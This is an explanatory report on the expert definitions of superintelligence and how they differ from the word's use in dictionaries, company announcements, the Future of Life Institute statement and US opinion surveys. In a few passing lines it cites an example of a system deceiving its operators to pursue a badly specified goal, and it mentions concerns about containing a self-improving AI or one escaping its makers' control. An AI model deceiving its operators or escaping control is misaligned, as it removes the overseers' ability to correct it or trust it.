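# How the public, the media and politicians understand superintelligence, and how that differs from expert definitions

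## What researchers mean by superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its standard technical sense in his 2014 book of that name. Researchers call a machine with such an intellect "artificial superintelligence", or ASI, and several of the largest AI companies hope to build one. Outside research, the word appears in opinion polls, films, headlines and draft laws, where it can mean a conscious robot, a very good product, the chatbots people already use or a coming catastrophe. Researchers themselves have written several definitions, and they disagree about which machines would qualify.

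### The definitions in order

The idea of superintelligence predates the term. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might outthink people, and that humanity would feel humbled even if it could still cut the power. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces artificial superintelligence to that warning and to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Those activities include designing machines, so a machine that fits this definition could design a better machine than its makers could. The definition therefore implies a chain of ever better machines, without a separate assumption that the first is good at engineering.

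*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields it names are social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. The definition doesn't specify the hardware, which could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can manage things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

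Under the tentative definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, a superintelligence must greatly exceed "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats the definition. This wording replaces the earlier "best human brains" with "humans" and "smarter" with "performance". The second change matters more than it looks, because researchers can measure performance without first agreeing on what smartness is. Shortly before the book came out, Bostrom had used a looser definition in a questionnaire that he and Müller sent out in 2012 and 2013. It asked experts about machines that would greatly surpass every human "in most professions", which is much narrower than virtually all domains.

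*Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), places AI systems on a grid by generality and performance. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people.) The performance levels start around that of an unskilled person, rise through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and end with a system that "outperforms 100% of humans". Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general system at that top level. The percentiles count only people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues add that an ASI might also do things no person does, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

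Later definitions require a superintelligence to outperform the best groups of people, not just the best individual. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building such systems, reserves the word for a system that outperforms collective human expertise across all domains. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that shares two authors with the Levels paper, mean a system that beats large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything. To illustrate the scale, they suggest a machine that outperforms tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the technology because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence themselves and use it to solve the problem.

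### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book also distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The book's example, quoted in Chen's *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (2023), is a brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of thinking in a little under nine hours.

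The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *collective superintelligence* defines it as many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. An example would be a million copies of one AI model dividing a research programme among themselves. This form does best on problems that can be split into parts and solved in parallel. The definition also relaxes the earlier exclusion of companies, since an organisation can now qualify in principle. Today's organisations presumably fail only because they perform far below the required level.

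Bostrom describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He compares this difference to the one between humans and other animals. A dog couldn't do algebra even with more time or other dogs to help, and people might be just as unable to solve some problems that a superintelligence could.

In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates how the three forms differ with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner. Quality is harder to quantify, since it is not obvious what ten times the quality would be. In Grace's summary of Bostrom, the three forms suit different tasks, but each could eventually produce the others, so in the long run they could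 all achieve the same things.

### AGI, human-level AI and the intelligence explosion

Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in a 1997 article about military technology, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Most researchers place AGI near "human-level AI" and below superintelligence, but they disagree about how far below. Genewein and colleagues define it as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is far below superintelligence. Aguirre's "full" AGI is closer, since it must perform at or above top-expert level on essentially all cognitive tasks, a standard no single human meets. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because people have only a subset of the abilities a truly general intelligence would have, and such an intelligence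 could take any of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence.

"Human level" is no more precise. Aguirre points out that people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work, and that a machine's strengths need not match anyone's. It can be far ahead of people in arithmetic and behind them in abstract reasoning. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase in their questionnaire and instead coined "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. The unevenness of machine abilities also makes it hard to treat AGI as a separate stage before superintelligence. Current models already outperform people in many respects, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

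An intelligence explosion is a hypothesis about how superintelligence might come about. People build a machine of roughly human ability, it builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and the gains may accelerate. The idea comes from Good's chain of machines. Genewein and colleagues treat self-improvement as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, alongside scaling up AGI, a change of technical paradigm and large collectives of AI agents. Most of the definitions do not depend on an intelligence explosion, so a superintelligence that took human engineers a century to build would still count. At least one definition differs. The top level in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires sustained, accelerating self-improvement as well as superhuman scores.

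### Three machines against the definitions

Every definition of superintelligence has to specify how many tasks a machine must excel at, whom it must outperform, and by how much. These choices can change whether a particular machine counts as superintelligent.

A Go engine that plays better than any person is superhuman at one task, but it meets none of the definitions of superintelligence, because all of them require breadth. Genewein and colleagues rule out such systems, naming DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example. In their ranking of narrow systems, Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo at the 99th-percentile level and its successor AlphaZero one level higher, under "Superhuman Narrow AI".

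None of the definitions would count a system that equals the median worker at most tasks as a superintelligence. It has the breadth, but it is compared with ordinary people and does not outperform even them. Genewein and colleagues would call it AGI. Morris and colleagues would call it "Competent AGI" if the workers are skilled, and they expect such a system to bring rapid social change.

The hard case is a system that beats the best human expert at nearly every cognitive task, but by a modest lead.

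| Definition | Breadth | Comparison group | Margin | Does the third system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any one person, however clever | "Far" | No: "nearly every" falls short of "all", and the lead is small |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much" | Only if a modest lead counts as "much" |
| Bostrom, 2014, as in Müller and Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | "Greatly" | Yes against typical people, doubtful against the best |
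| Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | 100% of humans | Any lead | Yes |
| Aguirre | All domains | Collective human expertise | "Far" | No, though it may be "full" AGI |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains | Large groups of experts | A clear step change | No |

The same machine can therefore be an ASI under Google DeepMind's 2023 definition but not under its 2026 one. Genewein and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They concede that a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI.

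Whether a system counts as superintelligent under Bostrom's definitions depends on the words "much" and "greatly", which don't specify how far beyond humans it must be. Attempts to quantify the gap have had little success. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) puts superintelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, but nobody has a scale for measuring those distances.

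*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* takes the statistical route. For each family of tasks $F$ it defines a margin

$$m(F) = \frac{q_A(F) - q_H(F)}{\sigma(F)},$$

where $q_A$ is the machine's average quality, $q_H$ is the average for panels of human experts working under the same constraints (or for the best existing automated system), and $\sigma$ is the standard error of the difference. A family passes if $m$ reaches a threshold such as 2, and the share of families that pass gives the breadth. Superintelligence requires a pass in every family tested.

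All three parts now have numbers, but the standard error shrinks as testers add tasks. Suppose the machine leads by 1 point on average and the differences between machine and experts have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 2, $m$ is 0.5, and the machine fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5, $m$ is 2, and the machine passes, although its lead has not changed. A threshold of this kind can show that a lead is real, but not that it is large, which is what "greatly" was meant to require.

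### What the definitions leave out

These definitions leave out much of what people associate with superintelligence, such as consciousness, a robot body, emotion and malice. This report calls such features "added traits".

In 1998, Bostrom explicitly left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Morris and colleagues do not require consciousness, because they define a system by what it can do and not by its internal processes. They also have a practical reason, since scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. Nor do they require a body. Their Levels paper concerns non-physical tasks and treats physical skill as a bonus that makes a system more general, though they allow that a machine might need a body to learn some things. The Kardashev-style scale is again the exception, because its top level includes measures of embodiment.

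Bostrom included social skills in his definition of superintelligence, and Morris and colleagues want tests of how well a system works out what other people think. A superintelligence would therefore have to be very good at dealing with a grieving person, but it would not have to feel emotion itself.

None of the definitions includes malice or any other motive. Morris and colleagues give a dangerous example, a system that deceives its operators to achieve a badly specified goal, but that is a claim about how a superintelligence might behave, and it needs its own argument. The definitions do not include dates either. Bostrom forecast superhuman AI within the first third of this century, but his definition would still hold if the forecast failed. The word also does not imply unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They expect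 physics and the mathematics of computation to limit it as they limit everything else, and they decline to promise that it could cure ageing.

Researchers disagree about whether their definitions should include autonomy, the capacity to act without a person directing each step. Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately. In their view, greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users still decide how much to grant. Their definition therefore allows for a superintelligence that only answers questions.

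### Whether the concept holds together

These definitions all depend on the word "intelligence", which researchers use more often than they explain. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey completed by 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents chose which of thirteen criteria were relevant to their own use of the word. They largely agreed on the top three, with 86% choosing generalisation (handling new kinds of data and situations) and 83% choosing each of adaptability and reasoning.

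Lower down the list, 35% ticked consciousness and 23% ticked embodiment. The written definitions of superintelligence don't require consciousness, but about a third of these researchers, each using their own notion of it, consider it relevant to intelligence itself. This makes it harder to claim that experts have a clear concept and the public confuses it with science fiction.

They were also reluctant to apply the word. Only 29% agreed that the systems of the time built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be. Students were much more willing than senior researchers, at roughly 56% against 23%. The answers about existing systems are now about two years old, which is a long time in this field, and the sample leans towards Western academics interested in the question. The finding that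 62% believe no adequate test of intelligence exists is probably less dated. Another 86 people started the survey without finishing, many of them stopping just after the questions about themselves. Højer and colleagues read this as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to say what they mean by intelligence, though impatience with a long form could also explain it.

A few respondents rejected the concept of intelligence outright. One wrote that it is no use for assessing humans, animals or AI systems, which have specific abilities that researchers can study one by one. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, raises a similar doubt about superintelligence, which it treats as an ill-formed concept. If intelligence is a bundle of loosely related abilities, then "more intelligent than" has no single meaning, and mice, humans and machines cannot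 be ranked on one scale. Defenders of the concept accept much of this argument. Müller and Bostrom write that it is unclear whether intelligence can be compared as more or less along one dimension, and Aguirre calls it "very multi-dimensional".

The usual reply is that measurable performance is enough. Morris and colleagues argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds that without empirical grounding, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers struggle to write good rules. Genewein and colleagues base their terms on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. They use the score, which they do not propose to calculate, to show that intelligence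 in this sense forms a continuum, so that one can talk about AGI and ASI as regions of it without drawing an exact border.

This reply works better for superintelligence than for human-level AI (AGI). An AGI is bound to be better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, so ranking it overall requires deciding how much each task counts. A machine that outperforms humans at virtually all tasks would rank higher under almost any weighting, so it matters much less that intelligence has many dimensions.

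Defining superintelligence by performance still leaves some ambiguity, because someone has to choose the tasks. Morris and colleagues don't offer a benchmark. They think it is impossible to list everything a general system could do, so they suggest a test that its maintainers keep adding to, and they hesitate to say what share of it a system must pass. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" has the same problem, because it doesn't specify whose interest counts.

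A system's performance is also a poor guide to its effects on society. Genewein and colleagues, citing Narayanan and Kapoor, do not rule out the possibility that AGI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt. The Levels paper deliberately defines its terms by what a system could do, so a machine that outperformed every human at nearly everything would be a superintelligence even if its owners never used it.

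## How the word has been used, from dictionaries to company announcements

English speakers used the word "superintelligence" long before anyone applied it to machines. Nerlich (2024) traces the word through the Oxford English Dictionary (OED) and Nexis, a news database, in a University of Nottingham blog post titled *Superintelligence*. The dictionary's first example, from 1822, refers to "divine superintelligence". In this sense a superintelligence is a being, usually God or a spirit. From 1839 the word also meant a spiritual or paranormal ability to grasp what lies beyond ordinary understanding. The modern everyday sense, "greater than normal intelligence", dates from about 1876.

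In the everyday sense of the word, people can be superintelligent. One of the dictionary's examples, from 1916, mocks the Germans for believing in "their super-intelligence". Another, from 2007, describes film nerds whose superintelligence makes up for their social and physical failings. Being clever isn't enough to meet any of the researchers' definitions. The 1822 sense is closer to Bostrom's in one respect, since in both a superintelligence is a kind of entity and not a quality that people have in varying amounts. So the word already had two meanings, a godlike being and plain cleverness, when computer scientists took it up. A dictionary records only printed uses, though, so it doesn't show how many readers today have either meaning in mind.

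The earliest English news article using "superintelligence" that Nerlich found in Nexis is a 1977 review of *Michaelmas*, a science fiction novel by Algis Budrys. Its hero is a newsman who secretly steers world events with the help of a self-aware AI that can get into any electronic equipment. The reviewer praised Budrys for his ability "not only to posit superintelligence but to dramatize it convincingly". A 1981 article on the "coming debate" about "creating superintelligence" predicted that people would have to decide, decades or centuries later, whether to build extremely intelligent machines, which some would see as a threat to the species and others as a natural step in human evolution. Nexis holds few newspapers from before the late 1970s, so the word may have appeared in the press earlier. Newspapers were using it for both fictional machines and possible real ones well before Bostrom's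 1998 paper.

### Counting the word

Nerlich also looked at how often the word appears. In the OED's chart, which covers 1920 to 2010, it is rare but slowly becomes more common. In Google's Ngram Viewer, which counts words in scanned books, its use stays flat until around 2014, the year of Bostrom's book, and then climbs sharply. News use in Nexis also first rises around 2014, then climbs almost vertically around 2022. Nerlich thinks ChatGPT probably caused the second rise. That is plausible, but OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so most of its effect must have come after that year. In Google Trends, searches for the word peak in 2020, when a film called *Superintelligence* came out.

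These figures show that the word became more common, but not what people meant by it. A book that cites Bostrom's title in a footnote adds to the Ngram count whether its author accepts his definition or has never read it. Many people who searched for the word in 2020 were presumably looking for the film, yet nearly all the related searches Google listed under the same graph were about Bostrom's book. The counts also miss other names for the same idea, such as "ASI" and the two-word "super intelligence", which the mathematician Hannah Fry used in a podcast title in 2024. The number of news articles containing the word would also rise if journalists simply wrote more about AI. Nerlich's figures cannot rule this out because they are not divided by the total amount of AI coverage.

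Nerlich's post includes a June 2024 article from India's *Economic Times* that repeated Bostrom's 1998 definition without naming him, then added a description, apparently from an IBM blog, of ASI as "an inexhaustible, hyper-intelligent super-being". A word count would not distinguish the two passages, although the first describes an intellect better than the best human brains and the second describes something much nearer to God, as in the 1822 usage. Nerlich concludes that the word is going back "from the digital to the divine". One article is weak evidence for that, and she says she has not read the thousands that followed the one from 1981. Finding out what writers mean by the word requires reading them, and the companies that say they are building superintelligence are a manageable place to start.

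### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's first posts on the subject stayed close to the research definitions. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used the word for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. "Most domains" is looser than Bostrom's "virtually all", but the posts are clearly about a general system far ahead of humans. Two months later, in *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike and Sutskever announced a team to work out how people could control such systems. They said they chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability.

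Altman was less exact in *The Intelligence Age*, a September 2024 essay. In the passage that Nerlich quotes, he says it is possible that "we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)", though it may take longer. Two to three thousand days from then would be between early 2030 and late 2032. The essay gives a rough date but no definition, so people could agree on what the machines can do by then and still disagree about whether Altman was right.

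In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that uses the word a dozen times without defining it or comparing the technology with human ability. He says it would help people achieve their goals, experience any adventure and "be a better friend to those you care about". He expects people's main computers to be devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. A good assistant could do much of this without outperforming any expert at anything.

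"Personal" refers mainly to who would control the technology and for what purpose, and leaves open how capable it would be. Zuckerberg contrasts Meta's plan with that of others in the industry, whom he does not name. He says they want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, while humanity lives on "a dole of its output". Elsewhere in the letter, he seems to have in mind something much more capable than an assistant. He reports glimpses of Meta's systems improving themselves, expects "novel safety concerns" and says that Meta will have to be careful about what it releases openly. The letter therefore uses "superintelligence" both for a helpful product and for a technology that might be dangerous to share.

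Journalists sometimes supplied the missing definition. Merriam-Webster's *Superintelligence* entry includes, among its recent examples of usage, a CNN report from two weeks after Zuckerberg's letter. The report describes Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as racing towards a point at which AI is "smarter than all humans at all knowledge work". That is close to what researchers mean, except in how far AI must surpass humans, but Zuckerberg had not promised it in the letter. Another example, from the magazine *Big Think* a week later, concerns a superintelligence that absorbs people as "mere neurons in its global cortex".

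### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft followed in November 2025 with a new superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. Fortune (2025) reported that a contract with OpenAI had until then barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) links the launch to the renegotiation of that contract and to Microsoft's wish to catch up in an expensive, crowded race.

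Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, takes AGI as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going "far beyond that performance". He then announces a plan to build humanist superintelligence, which would instead consist of systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. He contrasts this with a machine "designed to beat all humans at all tasks".

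Suleyman's reason is safety. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain a system that becomes smarter than they are and keeps improving. Several narrower systems should be easier to control. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission", and Albergotti reports that Microsoft would accept less than maximum capability in exchange for control. This may well be sensible engineering, but it means that Microsoft applies a word for the most capable minds imaginable to a programme that deliberately limits capability.

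The required lead over humans is also smaller. Suleyman expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years and describes it as "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", along with planning and prediction in hospitals. Researchers' definitions require a superintelligence to exceed expert level. On the team's web page, Suleyman gives a shorter definition, "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". Apart from "advanced", this definition covers only how the system behaves and whom it serves. It therefore excludes any AI that escaped its makers' control, even one capable enough to be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

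### Medical superintelligence

The medical work is the best test of the narrower usage, because Microsoft has published results. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, introduced the system, MAI-DxO, in June 2025, before Microsoft formed its superintelligence team. For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the researchers tested it on interactive puzzles made from case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or AI system has to ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis, while the researchers track accuracy and estimated cost.

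MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", a program that directs existing language models. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask, which tests to order and how to revise their hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 model alone was 78.6% accurate, at an estimated $7,850 per case. With the orchestrator, it was 79.9% accurate at $2,397 per case, or 85.5% accurate at $7,184.

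The journal *Science* published the full study on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) appeared the same day. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases. Doctors scored 36% with access to textbooks and online references and 22% without it. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

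These leads are large, but their size depends on the comparison. Access to references cuts the system's advantage on the complex cases from nearly four times the doctors' score to a little over twice. The doctors were also generalists working alone, and Syzov (2026) points out in *Microsoft Says Its AI Surpasses Doctors' Diagnosis in Complex Cases*, a report in Ukrainian, that specialists or teams usually handle such cases. The cases were simulations, so the study did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, in which consenting patients will receive normal care and also talk to MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its advice with the doctors'.

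The study therefore shows that the system is much better than individual general doctors at diagnosing written cases. Like a Go engine, it is too narrow to be a superintelligence, since diagnosis is only one part of one profession. It might count as "Superhuman Narrow AI" in the ranking by Morris and colleagues, but this is unclear from the study because the best diagnosticians in each specialty did not take part.

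Microsoft has its own definition. In Syzov's account, medical superintelligence means outperforming the strongest health systems that humans run today, in medical reasoning and in coordination, at every stage of care. This definition covers only medicine, but it is demanding because it compares AI with whole organisations, as the definitions from Aguirre and from Genewein and colleagues do. MAI-DxO has not met this standard either. Suleyman fairly called the result a step towards medical superintelligence, but a reader who sees only the phrase "medical superintelligence" next to a score of 83% could easily conclude that it has been achieved.

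The results also cast doubt on how specialized Microsoft's example of a domain-specific superintelligence is. The system is a medical program, the orchestrator, built around a general-purpose model. Syzov reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The orchestrator raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5, the newest model, from 72% to nearly 87% on the complex cases, but on the emergency cases, which were more ordinary, the model scored about 85% with or without it.

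### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, two weeks before Microsoft announced its team, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is effectively a research definition, although "all humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together.

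| Source | At what | Better than whom | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Most domains | Experts, and AGI | "Dramatically" more capable than AGI |
| Meta, July 2025 | The owner's personal goals | Not stated | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans | "Significantly" |
| Suleyman on humanist superintelligence, November 2025 | Chosen domains | Expert level, in the medical example | Not stated |
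| Syzov on medical superintelligence, October 2026 | Medical reasoning and coordination | The strongest human-run health systems | Any lead |

The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. More than 800 people had signed at the launch, and the number later passed 100,000. The range of signers is good evidence that worry about the technology crosses political lines, but weaker evidence that they all mean the same thing by "superintelligence". People sign a statement because they agree with its demand, and the definition is in the introduction, not in the sentence that states the demand. Anyone who saw only that sentence in a news report had to decide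 for themselves what the word meant.

The Statement's introduction also separates superintelligence from "innovative AI tools", which the organisers think may greatly benefit health and prosperity. By that distinction, a diagnostic system is a tool, and the proposed prohibition would not cover it. Microsoft, however, calls this kind of product "medical superintelligence". Someone who knew the word only from Microsoft could reasonably think that Hinton and Bengio want to prohibit diagnostic systems.

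### Marketing or a direction of work

Companies may use the word more loosely because it sells. Microsoft was already using it for its medical work in June 2025, and named a team after it once a new contract let the company pursue AGI on its own. Zuckerberg's letter moves from superintelligence to glasses, which Meta makes. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, puts the word in quotation marks and asks why the pitch feels so underwhelming. Suleyman's essay ends by inviting "highly-ambitious" people to apply for jobs. A grand name probably helps with recruitment, and perhaps with investors. Still, this evidence is circumstantial. The documents show when the usage became looser, but not why, and Suleyman's safety argument for the narrower aim deserves an answer whatever his motives were.

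The companies' defenders can reply that the word names what they are working towards, just as a cancer institute need not have cured cancer. This defence suits OpenAI's 2023 posts, which describe a future system and set up research on controlling it. It also covers some of Microsoft's language. Suleyman calls the diagnostic paper a "directional example" that shows signs of progress towards medical superintelligence, and the 2026 title includes the word "Building". But Zuckerberg's letter does not describe a goal in enough detail for anyone to judge whether Meta is getting closer to it. Microsoft's goal is reasonably clear, but it is not what researchers call superintelligence, and Suleyman openly says that he wants to avoid building a machine of that kind.

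The research paper *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) also uses the word for narrow systems, calling those with superhuman depth in one bounded field "domain-specific superintelligence". This suggests that the narrow sense is not purely a marketing invention, though the paper came out after Microsoft's announcement and may have been influenced by it. The paper also argues that one such system is not enough. A single clinical decision, for example, can involve kidneys, hormones, drug interactions, insurance rules and the patient's own habits, so the paper proposes "societies" of specialist systems that together supply breadth.

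In that proposal, the society as a whole comes closest to what Bostrom meant by superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar route, in which superintelligence emerges from a network of specialised AGI agents even though no single agent has it. This possibility complicates Microsoft's safety argument. Suleyman expects narrow systems to be easier to contain and imagines a series of them for different fields. If Microsoft or its customers later connected those systems to work on problems together, the result could have the breadth he set out to avoid, and containing it would again be a problem.

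## What people say when the words are left undefined

When a survey question uses a word such as "superintelligence" without defining it, people have to answer from their own understanding. This is the most direct way for a survey to find out what the word means to the public. A question that starts with a definition measures how people react to that definition. Someone who pictured a killer robot before reading the definition may give the same answer as someone who knows Bostrom's book.

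The main US survey to use "superintelligence" without defining it asked people for numbers. Researchers have to infer from a number what someone took the word to mean, and people who understand it differently can give the same number. Answers in people's own words show more directly what they have in mind, but the open-ended surveys asked about "AI" instead.

### Two years, five years and five years

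The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, tracks American opinion in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports the results of an extra questionnaire that the institute gave to 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. The sample came from online panels and was balanced to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. In three questions, the institute asked people to guess "how many years from now" the first "artificial general intelligence", the first "human-level AI" and the first "artificial superintelligence" would be created.

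The questionnaire defined "robots/AIs", "large language models" and "sentience", but Pauketat and colleagues deliberately left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined because they wanted answers "without researcher-imposed definitions". The median answers were 2 years for AGI and 5 years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, according to a later summary by the Sentience Institute. At least half of those who gave a date therefore expected superintelligence by about mid-2028.

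These medians exclude everyone who thought the technology would never arrive, so they are earlier than the median for the whole sample would be. If one person in five said "never", for example, and those answers counted as later than any date, the full sample's median would fall 62.5% of the way through the dated answers instead of halfway. Forecasts can run to decades or centuries, so that median could be much later than the five years reported for superintelligence.

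Most of the researchers' definitions place AGI close to human-level AI, so it is odd that the public's median forecast for AGI was two years, three years sooner than for human-level AI. The Sentience Institute infers that the typical adult expects AI to become general first, and to reach human-level and superhuman ability soon afterwards. That makes sense if "general" means able to do many different things, well or badly. ChatGPT was about six months old at the time, and a slightly better version might have seemed general enough. But the two-year median would also fit if people who had never come across the term "artificial general intelligence" took it to mean AI in general, and gave a small number because AI seemed to be arriving already.

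The two-year forecast fell due in mid-2025. Nobody can say whether it was right without choosing the definition that the question left out.

Respondents also got some hints from earlier parts of the survey. At the start, they read that robots/AIs are "intelligent entities built by humans", with examples that included robots and virtual copies of human brains. Before making their forecasts, they answered questions about risk, including one on banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". To someone who didn't know what AGI was, that phrase could suggest that some AGI is not smarter than humans, which might have led people to expect AGI earlier than superintelligence.

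It is also unclear how many people had a view at all. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, Pauketat and colleagues asked whether people had heard of various AI companies and systems, and included decoys such as "Talos Systems" to see how many would claim to recognise them. The forecasting questions had no such check. Asking when the first "artificial metaintelligence" will be created, for example, would show how many people give a date even for a made-up technology.

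The Sentience Institute argues that if people expect these technologies within five years, policymakers should expect more support for laws on AI. This may be right, but it depends on what people were forecasting. Someone who expects a much better chatbot by 2028 and someone who expects a machine that outthinks all of humanity by then could both have answered "five", but they probably want different laws.

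Pauketat and colleagues call the questionnaire a one-time supplement, so its answers all date from a few months after the release of GPT-4. Chatbots have since become far more capable, and Meta and Microsoft have advertised superintelligence as a product or a programme. People asked the same question today might have something else in mind.

### What the equal medians imply

The equal medians for human-level AI and superintelligence make it tempting to conclude that the public thinks they are the same thing. But each median comes from a separate question, and two medians can match even if nobody gave the same answer twice. Here are five imaginary respondents:

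| Respondent | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 9 |
| D | 30 | Never |
| E | 40 | Never |
| Median without "never" | 5 | 5 |

All five think superintelligence is harder than human-level AI. The medians are equal only because D and E, who have the longest forecasts, are missing from the second column.

If everyone had given a date for both human-level AI and superintelligence, and had put superintelligence at least a year later, its median date would also be at least a year later. The survey's medians were equal, so either some people dated superintelligence no later than human-level AI, or the "never" answers hid a gap, or both. We can't tell which from the medians alone. A better calculation would take the gap between each person's two dates and then find the median gap, which other researchers could do with the data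 Pauketat and colleagues have published.

Even a person who gave the same number twice might have done so for different reasons. They may have taken both terms to mean "smarter than us". They may have understood the difference but expected an intelligence explosion to bring superintelligence within months, a gap that would barely show in an answer given in years. Or they may have had no opinion on either technology and chosen five because it was a convenient guess, since all three questions began with "If you had to guess".

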